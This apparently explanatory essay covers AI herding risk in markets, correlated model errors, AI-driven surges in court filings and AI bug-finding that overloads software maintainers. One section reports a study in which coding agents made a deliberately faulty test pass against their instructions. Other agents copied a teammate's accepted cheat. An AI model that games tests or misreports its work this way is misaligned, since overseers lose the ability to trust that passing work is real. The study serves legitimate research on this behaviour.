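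The SEC soon approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across all American markets for five minutes. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 but suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market on two of the first four trading days. Critics argued that investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped, much as depositors hurry to withdraw money before a bank runs out of cash. In a contribution to the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Adrian credits circuit breakers with helping to contain stress in heavily traded markets, but expects them to work less well where trading is private or spread over many venues.

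### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

The trading programs in the 2010 crash mostly reacted to prices and volumes. AI agents that share files and messages can also copy each other's methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how far one kind of misconduct, reward hacking, spreads this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in writing before running it.

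Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats.

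The results below come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of copying alone. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence was enough to make 44% of lone agents cheat. Copying still had a large effect. When Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

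Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat the acceptance of earlier cheats as permission, and the agents' written reasoning often cited that acceptance. But agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which may be why many copied rejected cheats too. In both the Flash Crash and these experiments, an automatic signal misled the systems that relied on it. Trading volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers in the crash, and in the experiments code could pass the tests without being good work.

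To study spread over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this gap may have other causes, because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned after the first round.

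The spread also had limits. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The timing of warnings also mattered. In one team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

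These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can spread misconduct, but not that it is spreading through real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. Companies can also use hidden tests or different models. A bank's agents might copy bad trades in a similar way, but nobody has shown that they do.

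### The same mistakes without any contact

AI models can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. Random choice would have given 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

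Asking several models therefore helps less than one might expect. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By a standard formula for averaging, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 if the correlation is 0.2.

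Choosing models from different developers is an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time (*p* = 20%) and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that rate to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the rate only to 8.2%. In tests of 15 models with one method of reading their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same amount, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly.

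These studies measure answers to fixed questions, and shared mistakes on topics such as Colombian law will not move a market. Correlated errors could cause a crash only if many firms let similar models trade large sums at the same time. Hedge funds can already act alike without AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, funds that held similar positions in British government bonds reduced their net borrowing against those bonds by 21%, and the market absorbed the sales.

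### What financial authorities expect

The hedge fund figure comes from the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee, which watches for risks to the whole British financial system, found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core trading and investment decisions. Firms thought the likely gains did not justify the systems' unpredictability. The committee said adoption could accelerate significantly once better technology changed that calculation. That point is the substitution threshold from the tractor example. If trading firms make similar calculations, many could cross it at about the same time.

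In April the Bank of England told Parliament that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding, in which traders act alike and deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In her speech *Agents of change* that June (2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank is working with the German central bank and an international research hub on simulations that test which features of AI agents lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a switch that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

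The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a consultation on AI in June 2026. The Board warns that institutions relying on the same few models, data sources and providers could behave alike and make a downturn worse, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November the Bank's committee also examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

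These are warnings about what could happen. None of the authorities has traced a real market crash to herding among AI agents. Software companies' shares fell in early 2026 because investors were reacting to news about AI, not because of such herding. A real case could be hard to recognise. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used identify the account behind each trade but not the software that chose it. Similar records could therefore show thousands of accounts selling together without showing that they relied on the same model.

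## Courts and public offices: what happens when filing becomes nearly free

Trading programs in 2010 could overwhelm a market in seconds. Courts and public offices work over months, and they are under new pressure from people using AI to write documents that used to take much more effort. *Friction*, the cost or effort of doing something, protects any office that must accept claims or complaints from the public, because most people who could file one never do.

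The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* lost this protection in February 2023, when it received about five times its usual number of stories and temporarily stopped accepting new ones. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* reports that, as far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and sent in the result. Unlike a magazine, a court generally can't stop accepting submissions for a few weeks and reopen with new rules.

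### Effort as a filter

Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects evidence on 50 activities that AI has made much easier. They include letters to elected officials, comments on proposed regulations, freedom-of-information requests, patent applications, insurance claims and challenges to tax bills. In one example, a cybersecurity firm cut the time needed to write a personalised sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. Narayanan marks the sources that are weak or have a commercial interest. Still, the examples were chosen because they fit a pattern, so the list, like a list of collapsed lakes, doesn't show how many offices coped without trouble.

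Friction limits how many submissions arrive, but it can also give the recipient information about the sender. A job applicant who spends an hour on a cover letter probably wants the job and can probably write. If AI writes the letter, the employer loses that information even if the number of applicants stays the same.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured this loss on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs. On 19 April 2023 the site introduced a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Only workers on certain membership plans had it, and employers could not see who used it. The researchers studied over 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after. They scored each letter by how closely its keywords matched the job post, and compared workers with and without access to the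 tool.

The tool raised a letter's score by 1.31 standard deviations, and the workers who had previously tailored their letters least gained the most. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact workers who sent well-tailored letters. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall appeared within the first month, although the tool wrote only about 17% of all letters. Letters written without the tool were affected too, because employers could not tell which letters had taken effort and gave less weight to all of them.

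Employers also found a substitute in workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs, though they consider this result preliminary. The market adapted within months, probably at the expense of newcomers with no reputation yet. The cause was abrupt in this case, because the tool arrived on a single day, five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

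Academic journals still screen submissions, but their editors have more to screen. *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), published by The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that between 2022 and 2025 the number of decisions on submissions rose by 43% and the number of papers that editors rejected without outside review rose by 72%. Such rejections rose from 1.69 to 2.49 per accepted paper. The figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI-written papers.

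### Why delays rise steeply near full capacity

A little queueing theory explains why a modest increase in filings can matter a great deal. Suppose an office works around the clock and can process 100 filings a day on average. Filings arrive at random moments, and the time each one takes also varies randomly. (The formula assumes an exponential distribution, in which most filings are quick and a few are very slow.) The average time between a filing's arrival and its completion is then

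1 / (100 − arrivals per day) days.

| Filings arriving per day | Average time to completion | Rough time for delays to settle at that average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 1 day |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 4 days |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 16 days |
| 98 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 99 | 24 hours | 13 months |
| Over 100 | Grows without limit | Never |

An increase from 80 filings a day to 95 adds less than four hours to the average wait, but an increase from 95 to 99 adds another nineteen. An office with spare capacity quickly clears the backlog from a busy period, while an office near its limit is still working through one backlog when the next arrives. Efficient offices are the most exposed to a rise in filings because they have little idle time.

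The right-hand column shows that an office can be in trouble for months before the trouble shows up in its delays. If arrivals rise from 95 to 99 a day, the average delay will eventually be five times as long, but it takes about a year to get there. Delays build gradually even when arrivals exceed capacity. At 105 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by five filings a day, and after a year a new filing waits about 18 days.

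This office also has no second stable state like the turbid lake's. If arrivals fall from 105 back to 95, it clears the backlog from a year of overload in about another year, so recovery is slow but there is no hysteresis. A real office could get stuck only through some additional feedback, for example if people respond to delays by filing more complaints about them.

### The rise in federal lawsuits without lawyers

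The most detailed evidence on courts comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, along with 46 million docket entries, which log every motion, order and hearing in a case. To look for AI-written text, they randomly sampled 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through a commercial detector.

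| Year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 23,210 a year | About 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | | | 18.0% |

The case counts cover fiscal years, which start in October, while the samples cover calendar years. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. The samples contain too few self-represented plaintiffs, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the archive.

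Shah and Levy explain the growth with a threshold, much like the farmer's choice between horse and tractor. People hire a lawyer if the lawyer's advantage over doing the work themselves is worth more than the fee. If AI makes representing yourself worth $1,000 more, everyone whose lawyer's advantage exceeded the fee by less than $1,000 now does better alone. Some people who would never have sued also start to find it worthwhile. The effect depends on how many people were close to the threshold, which differs by type of case. Before AI, 51% of civil rights cases were self-represented, compared with 3% of patent cases. Consistent with the model, the self-represented share rose sharply in the types of case where it was already high and barely moved in the others.

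Each self-represented case also produces more paperwork. Docket entries in the first 180 days rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3 per case. Because the number of cases per court also rose by almost 90%, total entries in that window were 158% above their earlier average by the second quarter of 2025.

Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Multiplying entries per case by the annual number of cases suggests that early paperwork in federal civil cases grew by around 40%. More than half of that increase appears to have come from cases with lawyers on both sides, because they are much more numerous than cases where someone has no lawyer. The estimate is rough because the docket data cover only 54 of the 94 district courts, and lawyers may be filing more for reasons other than AI.

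In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) reached similar figures from about 2.8 million filings and examined whether the change was sudden. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Cohen-Sasson fitted one straight line to the quarters before the release and another to those after it. If ChatGPT had caused an immediate jump, the second line would start well above the end of the first, but the gap was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Instead, the share began to rise faster as people adopted the tools, going from under 0.1 points a year to about 3.

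### How much of the rise AI explains

Shah and Levy say they cannot identify a causal effect, because everyone got access to the same AI models at once and no unaffected courts were left for comparison. They nevertheless call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that accounts attributing the rise in filings to AI ignore other causes. Filings were already rising in 2021, household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Federal agencies have also withdrawn from enforcement since early 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, which leaves more people to bring their own cases.

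The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People sued over a debt are defendants, and the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The number with only a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented litigants whose court fees were waived for lack of money fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If hardship were the main cause, that share would probably have risen.

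The retreat from enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause, because the largest increase came in fiscal 2025. But it can't explain the rise to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of government. AI probably can't explain the whole increase either. In 2023 the number of self-represented cases was already 18% above its old average, while only 1% of sampled complaints contained AI text. AI probably caused a substantial part of the later growth, but nobody yet knows how much.

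### State courts and unreliable detectors

State courts handle nearly all American lawsuits, but there is less evidence about AI's effect on them than on federal courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that new civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court administrators did not know whether AI was responsible. AI seems unlikely to have caused the 2023 increase, because AI text was still rare in federal complaints that year.

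By 2026, AI-drafted court complaints were no longer rare. Stanford researchers examined complaints in four state courts, and Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in Santa Clara County, California. The same is true in San Francisco, and the figures exclude debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

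The same researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, so it gives a detector fewer cues. To calibrate their estimate, they used filings that almost certainly involved AI, because judges had found invented cases cited in them. They combined these with control documents, then estimated how many new filings looked more like the invented-citation filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. This makes "more than a third" much more credible than a raw detector score. However, the estimate still measures resemblance, and it counts complaints that AI polished along with those it wrote entirely.

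The result also affects how far to trust the federal figures. Georgetown Law's response criticises Shah and Levy for relying on one commercial detector whose cited benchmark did not include legal text. Their 800 complaints from before ChatGPT partly answer this, because they show how often the detector wrongly flags human-written legal documents, but not how much AI text it misses.

### Whether the courts have broken down

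If courts worked like the example office, the delays should be visible by now. Total federal civil filings in fiscal 2025 were about 14% above their pre-AI average. A similar increase would raise the office's filings from 85 to 97 a day and its average delay from 1.6 to 8 hours.

Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented cases ending within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. They counted only cases filed early enough for 180 days to have passed, because otherwise recent cases would seem to end quickly only because the slow ones were still open. Since there were more cases, the number that courts finished within 180 days roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000.

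Outcomes hardly changed either. Judges dismissed 63% of the cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 60% before. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

The results may differ from the queueing model partly because much of the time a lawsuit takes is spent waiting for the parties to meet deadlines, not for a judge. Judges can also spend less time on each filing, which would keep case durations stable while the quality of decisions fell. Neither study measures quality. The data may also be too old to show delays, since the 180-day measure stops with cases filed in mid-2025 and the queueing example suggests that delays can appear long after the extra work does.

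Some judges have turned to drastic measures to cope with the surge in filings, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. But in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other American judges say AI-assisted cases are easier to rule on, even if there are more of them. A clear, typed complaint may take less time to understand than a confused handwritten one, so the workload may not grow as much as the number of filings.

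Federal courts have not broken down, and there is no good evidence yet that they have become slower. They are under an unusual kind of strain, though, because they have few ways to expand, while a self-represented plaintiff can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. Congress last substantially increased the number of district judges in 1990, and judicial policy bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions.

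This complicates the slow-diffusion view, which Narayanan helped to develop. Organisations that adopt a technology slowly usually delay its effects, as AT&T did with automatic switching, but their slowness makes the effects worse when outsiders adopt it first. People filing in court have adopted AI within three years, while the courts deciding their cases mostly have not.

Shah and Levy warn that government agencies could also accumulate more lawsuits than they can handle, because the cost of answering a suit has not fallen along with the cost of filing one. They name civil rights, immigration and benefit appeals as the main areas of growth. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose in civil rights cases but fell by 3.7 percentage points in immigration and 2.3 in Social Security, though the number of self-represented cases in those two areas could still have grown.

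### What plaintiffs gain

The effort of drafting a complaint is a poor way to ration justice, because it may deter a tired or badly educated person with a strong case more than a determined person with a weak one. The court data give some support to this criticism, since the mix of outcomes barely changed when filing became easier. If effort had mostly kept out weak cases, the share of cases dismissed should have risen. The small change suggests that effort limited the number of cases without doing much to select the good ones.

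More people who represent themselves are also getting settlements. Among their cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, though nobody has measured what those settlements were worth.

Cohen-Sasson is more sceptical, and distinguishes being able to draft a complaint from being able to obtain a remedy. Cohen-Sasson checked 12,842 complaints for signs of AI use, such as sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form, the share with strong signs of AI rose 13.9 percentage points from its level before ChatGPT. Complaints with strong signs of AI cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the rest. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs won no more often.

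The higher dismissal rate among AI-flagged complaints is consistent with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy report. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point. The gap may also partly reflect timing, because AI-flagged complaints are more recent on average, and the recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately the ones judges dismissed early. Even if timing explains none of the gap, the flagged plaintiffs might have done just as badly without AI, or might never have reached a court.

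### What courts have tried

Courts have responded most visibly by punishing errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks court decisions about false AI-generated material, has counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). He says the rate is still increasing. One federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. Penalties may deter careless lawyers, but they don't reduce the number of accurate filings.

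Disclosure rules have a similar limit, because a judge who knows that AI drafted a complaint still doesn't know whether the claim is any good. Most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI, while state rules are patchy. According to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, North Carolina's supreme court has left the matter to local districts, and only one trial court district has issued an order.

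Courts can also bar people who repeatedly file meritless cases from suing without permission. This works against a few prolific litigants but would miss most of the new cases. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones.

Expanding capacity looks more promising, because a small increase can shorten delays sharply when an office is close to its limit. At 99 filings a day, raising daily capacity from 100 to 105 cuts the average delay from 24 hours to 4. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that some state judges face more than 100 cases in a morning and that over 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once. Texas is trying out AI to sort cases into categories, according to Michigan News Source. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing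 the ban on AI-assisted opinions, sending simple cases to lower-ranking judges, or creating a new court that handles the simplest ones mostly with AI. These options also carry risks, since an AI that sorts thousands of cases could repeat the same mistake in all of them.

Courts could also use AI to improve filings before they reach a judge. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes plans to test AI error checks, referrals to legal help and clearer notices for tenants without lawyers, in partnership with the Los Angeles Superior Court. If these tools succeed, they could reduce the work each case creates without keeping anyone out of court.

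Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. For courts, the difficult choice is whether to make filing harder again. A higher filing fee would immediately reduce the number of cases and, unlike an AI detector, would be hard to get around. But it would also turn away people who can't afford it, when the main benefit of cheaper drafting is that people need less money to be heard.

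## Software security in 2026: more flaws found than can be fixed

Software projects have to deal with every report of a security flaw, much as courts have to deal with every complaint that people file. A security flaw, or *vulnerability*, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. Finding one used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI systems now find them in bulk, but somebody still has to check each finding and repair the code.

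### How disclosure is supposed to work

Most people who look for flaws follow a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers and agrees to keep it secret for a while, often 90 days. The maintainers check the report, write a fix and release a new version. They then publish a description of the flaw, usually with a *CVE* number that identifies it in a public catalogue, and users install the update.

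Keeping a flaw secret protects users until there is a fix. Publishing it lets users know they should update, but also shows attackers where to look. Even if the maintainers release a fix without describing the flaw, attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what changed. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before the maintainers know about it. An *n-day* is a flaw with a published fix that some users have not installed.

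Large companies such as Microsoft pay staff to handle reports of security flaws. But much of the internet depends on open-source software, which anyone can use and copy for free, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

### One project's year

One such program is curl, which moves data across the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and games. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project's workload in unusual detail.

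According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), security reports arrived in 2025 at more than twice the rate of earlier years. Many were junk from people who had asked an AI to find a flaw and sent in whatever it wrote, hoping for a reward. The maintainers ended the reward scheme on 1 February 2026. By April, reports were coming in at about double the 2025 rate, but most were now good. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

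The rewards ended at nearly the same time as AI tools improved. Ending them probably drove away people who were sending junk for money, but it can't explain a record number of good reports, so better AI tools probably account for much of the change. For the maintainers, this was a threshold, with AI reports going from mostly worthless to mostly useful within a few months.

It also made their work harder. A maintainer can reject an invented flaw quickly, but a real one needs a fix, a test, a published description and a new release. By the summer the team was so tired that it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no emergency arose.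 Other open-source projects took breaks too. Unanswered bug reports and proposed changes piled up during the month, then fell back to normal once the maintainers returned. Stenberg doesn't know whether attackers gained anything from the pause, but would be surprised if they had.

The established process could still handle a serious flaw. On 15 September, Anthropic reported one in curl that its new scanning service had found. The curl team confirmed it within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. The flaw reported by Anthropic was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated "high", the second-highest of its four levels. The maintainers thought it would be very difficult to exploit in practice.

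Flaws of low or medium severity were the larger burden on curl's maintainers, who felt overloaded. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high". Since 26 October, curl has handled these lesser flaws in public from the moment someone reports them, so that outsiders can help judge reports and write fixes. This also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, which Stenberg accepts only because these flaws are not terrible. The maintainers could not ignore such reports either, because someone else could get a CVE number assigned to a real flaw that curl had dismissed.

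In April, Stenberg predicted about 50 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026. By November there were 81. If the confirmation rate stayed at its April level, the project received more than 500 reports, or nearly two for each day it accepted them.

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one go. The maintainers had asked to join the service, and they reached these verdicts:

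| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last of these would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Some of the other suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but most took human effort to turn into working code. The scanner found mistakes well but was poor at judging which ones mattered. Many of the problems involved combinations of settings that no user had ever encountered. Stenberg had also begun to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed. If the findings stay this trivial, the project may leave the programme.

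### Thousands of findings, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic had started searching for flaws on a much larger scale in April. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The first column below comes from the 22 May version. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) pointed other developers to the dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

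| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The comparison is approximate, because Anthropic's May figures covered only Mythos and the later ones include other Claude models. But for every 30 possible flaws the models found, outside firms reviewed about nine, maintainers received about seven reports, and one flaw was fixed. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report.

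The number of reported but unfixed flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many reports are recent and fixes take time. Some flaws will never need a fix, and the 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without an outside check may include false alarms.

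The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them new between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings. VulnCheck took these fix counts from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings, and not from the totals on Anthropic's dashboard. The two have disagreed for months. In September, VulnCheck noted 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in the period for which VulnCheck reports 15. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the number of new findings.

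VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, because curl's maintainers rejected so many reports. Much of this disagreement is over what counts as real. The security firms include flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because users rarely run the affected code. By a similarly generous standard, 41 of the 45 reports to curl (91%) identified a real problem. The curl reports had no outside review and were nearly all of low severity, so they are a poor test of the findings that Anthropic's reviewers selected. They are more useful for estimating how much work an unfiltered scan creates for maintainers.

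More than 1,600 entries in the ledger duplicate flaws that others had already reported. VulnCheck treats them as a sign of waste, since other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's findings wait in a queue. The duplicates also suggest that keeping a finding secret protects users for less time than it used to, because if other researchers can find the same flaws with their own tools, attackers probably can too.

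Organisations with paid staff have coped better. When Anthropic began reporting crashes to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Mozilla asked for them all in bulk, including unchecked ones. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single release. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, a record at the time, and the company attributed the surge to AI discovery, according to The Next Web (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that other updates contained as many as 1,000 fixes by October, but warns that such totals give defenders little information because some bugs are easier to exploit than others.

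### A hundred thousand entries

The public catalogue has grown just as fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA cited a projection of 96,000 for the whole year, and both counts had passed it with more than six weeks left in the year.

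CVE totals are a rough measure of how many flaws people find. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that CVEs are dated by publication, not discovery. One finder may publish a batch of flaws months after finding them, and companies often fix flaws in online services without requesting a CVE. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in CVEs to AI-assisted searches, but CVE records have no standard label for AI, so nobody can count the share directly.

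Mythos can't be the main direct cause. VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVEs in 2026 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total. The timing also suggests a broader change. Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, tracks the more serious flaws that twenty large technology companies publish each month, and finds that the steep rise had already begun in February. The quality of curl's reports improved in March. Both changes came before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April.

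Mythos brought a jump in capability, though a small one by historical standards. Epoch AI places it around seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, which mostly measure how well AI can turn a flaw into a working attack. The 2007 jump in computer chess was more than five years ahead of its trend.

Counts of the flaws AI systems have found are more dramatic. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first AI discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability to 2024. Through most of 2025, reports of such discoveries came in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 flaws in February 2026, and Anthropic then reported thousands from Mythos. But these counts also depend on the length and budget of each search, so they don't measure the models' ability alone.

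Serious CVEs rose further after the announcement. Epoch AI (2026) counts about 1,550 CVEs of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The announcement may have encouraged companies to search their own code, with Mythos or other models. On this evidence, AI's ability to find flaws improved quickly over several generations of models, with a modest extra step in April, so one unusual model can't account for the surge in reported flaws.

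### Whether attacks rose as well

More published flaws are not necessarily bad news, because the flaws were already in the software and publication usually comes with a fix. The harm to users depends on whether more attackers exploit them.

The most detailed comparison of discovery and exploitation is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google recorded attacks on 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The average number of vulnerabilities attacked per month therefore rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. Average monthly disclosures rose faster, by nearly 90%, using CVE.ICU's total for 2025.

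According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), attackers used only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those months. That share will grow, since attackers had little time to use the newest ones. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, which implies that other exploited flaws, mostly n-days, rose from under 3 a month to more than 6. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and build attacks from them.

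Google's count of exploited flaws that it rates as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

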